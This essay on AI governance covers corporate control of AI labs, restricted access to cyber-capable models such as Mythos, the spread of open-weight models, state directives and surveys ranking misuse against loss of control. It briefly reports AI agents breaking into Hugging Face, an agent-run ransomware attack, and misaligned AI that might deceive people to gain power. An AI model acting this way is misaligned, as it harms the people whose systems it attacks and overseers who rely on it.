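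Intervention can also go too far. A government that takes over AI development to protect the public from private owners creates the job that Nathan Reeves holds in the story. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise against centralising development unless other dangers require it. They prefer government oversight of several projects and want companies to share capabilities with more people, though wider sharing has its own drawbacks.

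### What charters, trusts and boards require

Amodei doubts that ordinary corporate governance is adequate for AI companies, because its purpose is to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud. The leading companies have added some unusual features to theirs, but most of these determine who makes decisions without limiting what those people may decide.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a Delaware public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people whom the company materially affects and the public benefit named in its charter. This lets directors turn down profit for the sake of safety, but does little to force them to. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so members of the public whom the company harms cannot. In a listed company, the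 shareholders who sue must hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

Anthropic's seven co-founders get 50.1% of the votes on general matters through a single special share, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can use that share to pass a proposal on these matters even if every other shareholder opposes it. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists five classes of common stock, of which the public could buy one.

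This could protect safety work from investors who want faster returns, but it does not protect the public from the founders. The main check on them is supposed to be the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board, which can normally dismiss a chief executive. But Mowshowitz finds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left. The arrangement probably stops a single founder from taking over if the other founders or the employees disagree. It offers much less protection if most of them are convinced that taking more power is the responsible thing to do.

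OpenAI's history shows the limits of a board's formal powers. Its non-profit board had the power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but most of the directors who voted to dismiss him soon lost their seats. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, a non-profit foundation kept the right to appoint the directors of the for-profit business. The two boards had largely the same members at the start, so one was unlikely to overrule the other.

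Anthropic has also tried to build a check into its models. It uses *Claude's constitution*, a document describing how Claude should behave, in training. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes the document's instruction that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The instruction applies "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". If the training works, it would restore some of the check lost when AI replaces people who could refuse.

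Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz notes that the document doesn't specify who has to approve changes. He thinks it is too early to make it hard to amend. That is sensible for a second draft, but leaving it easy to amend means Anthropic can still rewrite the rule meant to restrain it. According to Davidson and colleagues, employees of AI companies also get "helpful-only" models, which have few safeguards and which an executive who wanted help with a plot would presumably try first.

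## Whether to restrict access or spread it

Keeping a dangerous AI capability away from criminals leaves it with the few companies that already have it. Spreading it so that nobody has to depend on those companies also makes it available to criminals. Most proposals for reducing one danger therefore make the other at least somewhat worse.

A developer can also give access to a limited group. If 200 hospitals, banks and utilities can use a model, criminals have far fewer ways to reach it than if a billion people can, and the developer is no longer the only one who knows what it can do. Anthropic tried an arrangement like this in 2026 with a model called Claude Mythos Preview.

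### Who got Mythos and who didn't

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that is good at attacking computers because it is good at programming. A model that understands complicated software well enough to repair it can also find its weak points. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* reports that the model found thousands of zero-day flaws in critical infrastructure and explains that the company wanted to give defenders a head start.

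In early April, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations and nobody else outside the company. The launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, Google, the bank JPMorganChase, security firms such as CrowdStrike, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. The other organisations also build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, and $4 million in donations to groups working on open-source security.

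Within two months the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June the company said it would add about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose organisations whose software an attacker could exploit with catastrophic results, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

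The programme left out nearly everyone who will need the most advanced security tools. Anthropic itself expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need them. If the true number is 200,000, the programme reached one in a thousand.

Starting with the largest software makers was sensible, because when Microsoft fixes a flaw, every customer who installs the update benefits without using Mythos. A small water company with old, custom-built software benefits much less, because it needs someone to examine its own system. It is also among the least likely to have a security team that could pass Anthropic's checks.

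Anthropic alone decided which banks, hospitals and countries could prepare for a new kind of attack. No law specified whom it had to include, and an organisation that disagreed with its decision could only ask again. Google, one of the launch partners, is also a supplier to Anthropic and owns some of its shares. Its inclusion isn't evidence of favouritism, since Google would be expected on any list of the world's critical software companies.

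### How soon others caught up

In June, when there was already one rival model, Anthropic predicted that many other AI companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse.

| When in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Early April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| By 30 April | GPT-5.5, comparable to Mythos Preview in UK government tests | The public, through OpenAI |
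| Around the end of July | Kimi K3, clearly weaker | Anyone with enough computing power |
| November | Kimi K3.1 Pro, comparable to Mythos 5, the June update of Mythos Preview | Anyone with enough computing power |

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote on a link blog that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos at finding security flaws but was already generally available. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that GPT-5.5 was only the second model to complete a complex simulated attack on a company whose network had no active defences.

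The public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so a criminal with an OpenAI account did not get everything that a Glasswing partner got. But Anthropic wrote in June that it lacked safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities, and that it knew of no other developer that had them. If that was right, keeping Mythos from the public gave less than a month's protection against a criminal who was good at getting around refusals.

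Restricting access bought more time against criminals who needed a model that no provider could monitor. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at computer attacks. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, reached a similar estimate using a different index and a newer model, GLM-5.3.

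AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the first open-weight model to reach that level. AISI tested both models on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones, and neither completed the hardest. Moonshot published the weights in November, about seven months after Glasswing began. Anthropic had a more capable model than Mythos 5 by then, so it still had a lead, but anybody with the hardware could now use the capabilities it had thought too dangerous to release in spring.

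Attackers can also run some open models very cheaply. In the July tests, one long attempt at a network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was the weakest of these on that test, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

### What seven months are worth

A head start is useful only if defenders use it to fix flaws. Suppose partners find 10,000 serious flaws in April, and criminals get an equivalent model seven months later. If the owners of the affected systems fix half of the remaining flaws every two months, about 900 are left by then. If they take two years to fix half, more than 8,000 are left. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the same restriction could be very valuable to a browser maker and almost useless to a power company.

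Anthropic recognises this problem. It says the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and repairing flaws rather than finding them. It plans to shift its support to that work, and many partners already use Mythos to write patches.

In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and others signed an industry letter that called the period before attackers catch up the "defenders' window". The letter predicted that AI-driven attacks would become more frequent and more complicated within months, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). But the defenders' window doesn't protect anyone from the models' own developers. The same week, OpenAI acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent its agents' breach of Hugging Face.

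By October, security teams had so many critical flaws to deal with that some people called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, treats it as the moment when AI's risks to computer security began to materialise, but also sees the strain on emergency security teams as a sign that the system is working, because more people are trying to patch the internet. Both readings could be right, since a successful search for flaws would produce a burst of disclosures, which also shows targets to anyone who can attack before the owners patch.

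### The government's hand on the switch

Restricting a model to a company's own servers gives some power to the government as well as to the company, and the government can use it quickly. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone.

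The directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. The company had reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and had confirmed that other public models could do the same.

This account comes from Anthropic, the injured party in the dispute, and the government may have had evidence that it did not share. But if the account is accurate, the supposed attack was an ordinary request from a defender. A rule that allows "find and fix the flaws in this program" but blocks "find the flaws in this program" would not work, because a criminal could ask for the fix and use it to work out the flaw.

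The directive surprised customers who thought of export controls as rules about shipping goods. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation and advises AI companies to consider whether they can check their users' nationality. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the company later restored Mythos 5 to "a set of US organizations" with the government's approval. A hospital in another country that had planned its defences around the model had learned that US officials could cut off its access.

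### A rule for spreading and withholding

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) proposes a rule for deciding which dual-use technologies, meaning those with both peaceful and harmful uses, to spread. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Under their rule, society should spread a technology widely if it favours defenders and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe.

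The rule works well in extreme cases, such as giving almost everyone a program that blocks malware or keeping instructions for a worse plague from almost everyone. But it doesn't cover tools that favour attackers without threatening a catastrophe. Voice cloning, for example, probably helps fraudsters more than banks, though nobody expects it to cause millions of deaths.

The rule is harder to apply to models that favour attackers in some cases and defenders in others. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI often favours attackers, but their own example shows that this depends on the target. Google updates Chrome constantly, so a flaw in it doesn't last long. The owners of a power grid may leave a flaw open for years, because the system can't stop for repairs or because the company that wrote the software has closed. A model that finds flaws therefore favours defenders of the browser and attackers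 of the grid, and the rule would require somebody to both spread and withhold it.

There are a few ways to split a model's uses when nobody can split the model:

- A developer can separate them in time, by letting defenders start earlier.
- It can separate them by user, as Anthropic intends to do by giving verified security teams abilities that other customers lack.
- It can keep the model and distribute what the model produces, such as patches, vaccines or better locks.

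Distributing the model's products is the most attractive of these options, because a patch for a web browser can protect billions of people who never use the model. But distributing them does nothing to stop the developer from becoming more powerful. If everyone's security depends on patches from one company's model, that company can decide whose software to examine next.

When none of this works, it is sensible to restrict a model at first and widen access later, because a company can't recall weights once it has released them. This argument is very strong when the danger is a plague. It is weaker when the danger is concentrated power, because a small group might take over while everyone else waits for access, and that might also be impossible to reverse.

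### The cryptographic findings

Attack and defence were unusually easy to separate in a case from December 2026. In their *Joint statement* on recent advances in cryptography, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had helped each of them find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. The weaknesses had always been there, and the companies did not think they were an immediate threat to the public.

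The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods secret. They also published the remedy, which is to switch to post-quantum cryptography. Mathematicians designed these newer standards to resist quantum computers, using different mathematics that doesn't have the same weaknesses. Both companies had planned to switch their own systems several years from now, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027.

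A bank can therefore protect itself without knowing how the attack works. This is the strongest example in favor of the rule in *Superintelligence Strategy*. The Mythos case is different because finding the flaw is most of the work in both exploiting and repairing it.

The separation is imperfect because researchers outside the two companies and the government can't check how serious the weaknesses are, and nobody can replace the world's cryptography in a month. Until it is replaced, the few people who know the methods have an advantage over everyone who relies on the old systems. The National Security Agency (NSA), one of the agencies urging the change, protects American communications and also spies on foreign ones. There is no evidence that it has used the findings to read anybody's messages, but outsiders couldn't tell if it had.

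Some officials apparently wanted a tighter restriction. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026), the NSA wanted further cryptography research confined to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. OpenAI and Anthropic did not announce a pause in their statement.

The strongest public case against slowing down discovery came from Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for helping to found modern cryptography. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure, especially when the people running a system need time to fix it, but distinguishes this from slowing the search for flaws. People trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried hard to break it and failed. If experts stop trying, the system is no stronger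 and its users no longer hear about its faults.

Goldwasser also argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies' experience supports this, since each found weaknesses separately. They haven't said whether these were the same weaknesses, but two sets of discoveries in recent months make it more likely that a third laboratory could find some too.

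Goldwasser, who co-founded a company that sells encryption products, would gain from the advice to use more cryptography, but the argument doesn't depend on that. A more serious problem is that the argument relies on open inquiry and independent peer review, which the companies can't fully provide while they withhold their methods. The companies fairly cite Goldwasser in support of continuing the research, but they now do it mostly out of public view. A reasonable compromise would be to give a group of independent cryptographers access to the findings and set a date for publishing them. Neither company has announced either step.

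Anthropic did publish other work the same week, on lattices, the mathematical structures behind much post-quantum encryption. Goldwasser notes that the attack it describes would need an astronomically large quantum computer. So far, the companies seem to withhold only research that somebody might be able to use now.

### The positions and their best arguments

Supporters of non-proliferation want to stop the most dangerous capabilities from spreading, as governments have tried to do with nuclear material. Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking advanced AI chips, protecting model weights from theft and having companies block malicious use. The best argument for non-proliferation is that in biology, defence is so much slower than attack that giving defenders the same model wouldn't help enough of them in time.

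Non-proliferation keeps getting harder as the cost of a given capability falls. It also requires someone to decide who counts as a "rogue actor", and whoever decides would be tempted to use that power against a company or country that is merely inconvenient. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise part of this danger and reject a single project with a monopoly on advanced AI, though chiefly because rival states would try to sabotage it.

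**Open release.** The best-known case for resilience is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, because institutions take a long time to adopt new tools. They doubt that anyone can enforce non-proliferation, since the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread. If enforcement succeeded, the world would depend on a few models, and one flaw could affect everybody at once.

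Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to put defences where the harm would occur. An email provider can block a phishing message whoever wrote it, and a DNA supplier can refuse an order whether or not the customer used a chatbot. These defences also work when access to the model is unrestricted, a considerable advantage now that anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

AISI, which takes misuse seriously, lists further benefits of open weights. Users can keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work and count on it not changing. Nobody can remotely switch off a model that a user has downloaded.

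The main difficulty is that institutions that adopt new tools slowly will also adopt new defences slowly, while a criminal gang can switch models in an afternoon. Open release also limits the owners' power less than it seems to, because someone who downloads an older model cannot match a company with a better one and the data centres to run millions of copies. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that investment in defence can make up for the spread of capabilities, because some technologies, including biological weapons, seem much easier to use for attack than to defend against.

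**Staged access** gives vetted defenders new capabilities first. Glasswing takes this approach, and OpenAI has adopted a version of it. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but initially limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. The best argument for staged access is that somebody will publish an equivalent model within months anyway, so the people who run hospitals and banks should have it first.

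Staged access is a good way to use a short lead, but it works badly as a permanent arrangement, because the longer a company decides who is trustworthy, the more its customers have to please it. Anthropic still limited Mythos 5.1 to a small set of vetted organisations months after the first launch.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to share strong capabilities widely enough that no small group has sole use of them. Independent institutions such as courts, legislatures, auditors, universities and rival companies could each have access for different purposes. The best argument for this is that a few dozen capable institutions might be enough to notice when an owner is lying, while it takes millions of users to create much risk from unknown criminals.

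If a parliament uses a model through the company's servers, the company can monitor its questions or cut it off during a dispute. Giving the parliament its own copy of the weights avoids this but creates another target for thieves. If 20 institutions held copies and each independently had a 1% chance of losing one to thieves in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 18% a year. A legal right to hosted access, with a neutral operator running the servers, would reduce both problems, though the operator would need protection from both the company and the government.

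A government could regulate AI companies or own them. Unlike the companies, which answer mainly to shareholders, it can answer to voters. A regulator could inspect unreleased models, require security and stop a dangerous release without owning anything. Public ownership would go further and remove the profit motive, but it would give control of the strongest AI to the government, which already controls the army.

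Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rate a US government AI project as low on misuse but high on "bad lock-in", meaning a lasting harmful order such as a global dictatorship. They rate light regulation as high on misuse and middling on lock-in. They prefer building the means to halt frontier AI everywhere, which they rate as low on misuse and middling on lock-in. These ratings are their own judgements and favour their own proposal. Even so, none of their four scenarios gets a low rating for both dangers.

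| Position | Against criminal misuse | Against concentrated power |
|---|---|---|
| Non-proliferation | Strong until others catch up or steal the model | Weak, since few people have access and someone must police the rest |
| Open release | Weak, and nobody can reverse it | Fairly strong against dependence on one provider, weaker against an owner with a better model |
| Staged access | Useful for several months | Weak, because the owner chooses the users |
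| Independent institutions | Fairly strong if they can protect the model | Strong if the owner can't cut them off |
| Public regulation | Depends on the regulator's speed and skill | Fairly strong against companies, weaker against the government |
| Public ownership | Fairly strong | Moves the power to the government |

No single approach works well against both criminal misuse and concentrated power for every technology. Sharing access with independent institutions comes closest, but hardly anyone has tried it on a large scale. For computer security, it makes sense to give defenders and independent institutions early access, then widen access on a fixed timetable. For the most dangerous biological capabilities, the case for restriction is stronger even over the long term, and independent institutions would mainly monitor the people with access.

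### Watching everybody

If restriction fails and a single person can cause a catastrophe, a society could try to catch attackers before they act. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom illustrates this with a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI analyses the recordings, and when it detects something suspicious, a human officer looks at the feed and decides what to do.

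Bostrom calls the device a "freedom tag", with evident irony. He calculates that if it cost around $140 per person per year, the world could run the system for less than 1% of its economic output. He presents it as something that might be necessary in a very bad situation, and discusses the danger that a despotic government could use it.

AI makes that danger worse by reducing the number of people who have to cooperate. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff to watch some 16 million people. If an AI system watched 8 billion people and wrongly flagged each of them once every ten years, it would produce about 2.2 million false alarms a day. If each alarm took an officer ten minutes, some 46,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could handle them all, about half as many people as East Germany used.

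Surveillance meant to stop lone attackers would also remove one of the main obstacles to a coup, because a ruler could use it to find the officers who planned to disobey before they had spoken to each other. Several independent bodies could divide up control of the recordings, but they would have to stay independent for as long as the cameras were running.

Much milder forms of surveillance than a camera worn around the neck already exist. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so it can investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards. This is a reasonable security measure, but it also means a private company stores a month of conversations from everyone who uses the model, probably including some people who regulate or compete with it.

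Governments could monitor computer hardware more than people. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest tracking shipments of advanced chips and building location checks into the chips. This would intrude much less on private life, and large data centres are hard to hide. It would not catch someone running a small model on a home computer, so it is better suited to dealing with powerful owners and large criminal operations than with people acting alone.

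### What governments have done and proposed

The June directive showed that the US executive could remove a commercial model from the market within hours and with little procedure. Anthropic said at the time that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The company has its own interests in how Congress writes that law, as its leaked bill showed.

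Members of Congress have since put forward three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news site Transformer, compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Main difference | Likely effect on the two dangers |
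|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | Could stop a dangerous model, but leaves companies more freedom until then |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before an advanced model's release | Good against misuse, but approval at release comes too late for a model that stays inside the company |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies | Gives outsiders the best chance of noticing what owners do with unreleased models |

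The SAFE AI draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against other people, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It has one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, more than twice as long as open-weight models have recently taken to catch up with closed ones. Evaluators could then inspect new models, but they couldn't do anything about the weights that other companies had published in the meantime.

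All three proposals would give the executive a formal power to block models. That would be better than a letter with no explanation, provided that courts can review the decisions and the regulator has to give reasons. Otherwise, a president could use the power to help a friendly company by delaying its competitors.

These restrictions would not affect a model that a company in Beijing has already published. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026), from the news site The Record, reports that they cited Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the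 models later would take years.

The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. That could protect a power company from a hidden fault in its software, but it would not keep criminals from using the models. The chairs also want the United States to build up its own open models. Those would give American firms an alternative to both Chinese developers and the few companies that sell closed models, but criminals could download them too.

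## How experts, the public and politicians rank misuse and loss of control

The case for restricting access to AI depends partly on which danger people rank first, since keeping a model inside the company that developed it guards against misuse by criminals but not against loss of control. Experts have rated misuse slightly higher than loss of control, but the gap is too small to be sure of the order. Among the public, the order depends heavily on how pollsters ask the question.

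### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 AI experts from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds without knowing who gave which answer. Between rounds, they see the group's ratings and reasons and can change their own. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all of them.

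The list had 24 risks, and each expert rated only those they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. According to the data page of MIT FutureTech, which led the work, the experts were asked "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" over the next five years. The main scenario assumed that governments and companies took no new measures against AI risks.

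Harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost at least $100 billion, or did comparable damage to society, such as a global collapse of democracy. Any one of these was enough, because experts were instructed to use the highest level that any type of harm reached.

| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Chance with "pragmatic mitigations" |
|---|---|---|
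| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |

The risk on the list closest to loss of control is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", though strictly speaking this describes misalignment. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that such a system might manipulate or deceive people to gain power. Saeri and colleagues report that sensible, affordable measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from this risk by 8 percentage points to 9%, which implies a chance of about 17% without them.

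The experts expected those measures to roughly halve the danger from both weapons and misalignment, and to reduce the danger from power centralisation by about two-fifths. But the survey didn't specify the measures, so one expert may have imagined a voluntary code and another a strict licensing law.

### Why the experts' order is uncertain

The experts' average for weapons and cyberattacks is about four percentage points higher than for AI pursuing its own goals. That gap is small, given that the interval for weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15% to 27.5%. The intervals reflect how much the average might have changed with a different group of similar experts, but not how far all of them might be wrong.

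"Dangerous capabilities", the top category in the table, includes both misuse and loss of control. It covers abilities such as deception, hacking and weapons design, whether the harm comes from a criminal, a misaligned system or an accident. A model that helps somebody make a biological weapon would also fit under "weapons and cyberattacks", and a model that attacks a power grid for its own reasons would also fit under "AI pursuing its own goals". Nobody can tell how much of the experts' 21.5% was for misuse and how much was for loss of control.

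Different groups of experts also rated the different risks. The panel had 84 members with expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and 125 with expertise in misalignment. If one group is more pessimistic than the other, the ranking partly reflects who rated each risk.

The $100 billion threshold is also a problem because ordinary crime could add up to it. At the 2025 rate, the losses that victims report to the FBI would total about $104 billion over five years, of which only about $4.5 billion would be linked to AI. An expert who blamed AI for all cybercrime could therefore predict a catastrophe without expecting any deaths, while one who counted only the AI-linked losses would be far below the threshold. Saeri and colleagues originally set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that each year.

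Vasco Grilo raised a similar doubt in a comment on *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (Slattery, 2026), a forum post in which one of the study's leaders announced the results. Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all causes and not only AI. If they would barely change, AI might simply have become associated with dangers that already existed. This is a good question for fraud and false information, which existed long before AI, but less so for misalignment, which can't happen without AI.

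The averages also hide disagreement. If 80 of 100 experts gave a risk a 5% chance of catastrophe and the other 20 gave it 85%, the average would be 21%, which is far from any expert's estimate. The real split is probably less extreme, but Saeri and colleagues say that experts differed sharply on how likely catastrophe was, especially on subjects without a track record, including misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation. One panellist doubted that AI tools were advanced enough to create their own goals. Others thought misalignment was unlikely but might be "rapidly catastrophic" if it occurred.

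Saeri and colleagues recruited the panel by inviting people from a database, asking them to suggest colleagues, approaching professional networks and letting others nominate themselves on a public form, so it was not a random sample of experts. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey. People who worry about AI may have been more willing to complete it. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, and only nine members said they worked for a frontier AI company.

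Specialists in a particular risk also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. In earlier forecasting tournaments, estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. But those tournaments defined catastrophe much more strictly, in one case as about 800 million deaths, so the estimates don't show that Saeri's panel was wrong.

Adding the probabilities together would be a mistake, as MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) points out. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If they were all different names for the same event, it would be 10%. The truth is somewhere between these cases, but the survey wasn't designed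 to measure how much the risks overlap.

### The experts' top three concerns

A separate question avoids some of these problems. Every expert saw all 24 risks and chose the three they were most worried would cause harm by 2030, without giving probabilities. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation with 23.5% and disinformation and influence with 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities got 21.6%.

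PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* puts misalignment at 18%. The article is not fully reliable on this question, because it lists fraud as the top concern, while the paper lists weapons and cyberattacks. If the 18% is right, misuse leads here too, by a wider margin than in the severity ratings.

But experts who feared loss of control could have split their three choices among misalignment, dangerous capabilities, loss of human agency, and risks from many AI agents interacting, while those who feared misuse could have split theirs among weapons, disinformation and fraud. Fewer categories for either danger might have changed which risk ranked first.

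The experts also answered before three major events of 2026: the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, a ransomware attack carried out largely by an AI agent, and the publication of Kimi K3's weights. The break-in might have raised their estimates for misalignment, and the other two events might have raised their estimates for misuse. Only a repeat of the survey could show which estimates changed more.

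Two news reports of the same results gave quite different impressions. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* opened with a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions", and explained further down that a large enough financial loss would also count. PPC Land complained that the debate had spent too long on science fiction, and gave most of its space to the environment, inequality and the concentration of power. It noted that the experts gave environmental harm a 17% chance of catastrophe, about the same as AI pursuing its own goals. Two articles can't show what the press as a whole emphasises.

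### What people say in their own words

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,023 US adults in June 2025. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high. Pew asked these people for the main reason in their own words, then sorted each answer into one or more categories.

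- 27% said that AI would erode human skills and connections, for example by making people lazy.
- 18% mentioned damage to accurate information.
- 17% mentioned people's ability to control AI.
- 11% mentioned use for nefarious purposes, including crime.

Among American adults who rated the risks as high, the share who mentioned control was six points larger than the share who mentioned nefarious use, although neither was the most common concern. Among all American adults, about 10% mentioned control and 6% mentioned nefarious use.

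However, "control" in this survey does not quite mean loss of control. Pew's example is a man in his sixties who wrote that "Society will be too slow to regulate and control AI." He was worried about slow governments, which could fail to stop either a scammer or a runaway machine. In another question, 61% wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, but a person can want to turn off a chatbot in an email program without fearing a machine takeover.

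The category for nefarious use also covered more than terrorism and hacking. Its example is a man who feared that criminals would fake people's faces and voices to steal identities or frame innocent people.

### What people say when they rate a list

In October 2025, the website Clearer Thinking used the opposite method. It recruited 403 Americans online and showed them descriptions of 16 concerns one at a time, in random order. For each, they chose a level of concern from "Not at all concerned" (0) to "Extremely concerned" (4). Travis M., in *What’s scaring people about AI?*, gives the ranking:

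| Place | Concern |
|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation, including deepfakes |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation |
| 3 | Authoritarian control |
| 4 | Loss of jobs |
| 5 | Concentration of power |
| 6 | Autonomous weapons ("slaughterbots") |
| 7 | Handing more and more control to AI |
| 13 | Superintelligence |

A superintelligence would be an AI system far better than humans at every kind of thinking. Concern about it ranked low but still averaged above 2, or "Somewhat concerned", as did every other concern except AI suffering, which came last. The top three concerns were clearly ahead of the bottom 12, but many other differences were too small to be reliable.

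The items on the list also affected the result. Scams represented everyday crime, but biological weapons, terrorism and attacks on computer systems had no separate items, so the ranking can't show whether people fear any of these more than a rogue AI. The description of superintelligence combined loss of control with concentration of power, warning that such a system might escape control and that one person who controlled it might be able to control the world.

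Americans also rated misuse as more worrying in a more recent poll, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026). It found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that people were "much more worried" about others using AI to do harm.

This comparison favours misuse because the two harms differ in size. People using AI to harm others could mean anything from a fake invoice to a massacre, while a threat to human survival means only the worst outcome. A fairer comparison might be between people using AI to kill thousands and AI killing thousands against its makers' wishes.

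| Survey | How people answered | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy and colleagues, June 2025 | Own words | 11% of those who saw high risks | 17% of those who saw high risks |
| Travis M., October 2025 | Rated 16 concerns | Scams 2nd | Handing over control 7th, superintelligence 13th |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 (experts only) | Chose three of 24 risks | Weapons and cyberattacks 26.8% | About 18%, according to PPC Land |
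| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Set questions | More worrying | 73% concerned about human survival |

Loss of control ranks above misuse only when people answer in their own words. Both rankings could be accurate. Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 17 rate their worry about loss of control 4 out of 4 and the other 83 rate it 1, while all 100 rate their worry about misuse 3. Asked for their main reason for worrying about AI, the 17 name loss of control, 11 others name misuse, and the rest name something else, such as jobs. Loss of control then ranks above misuse as a main reason, but misuse has the higher average rating, at 3 compared with about 1.5.

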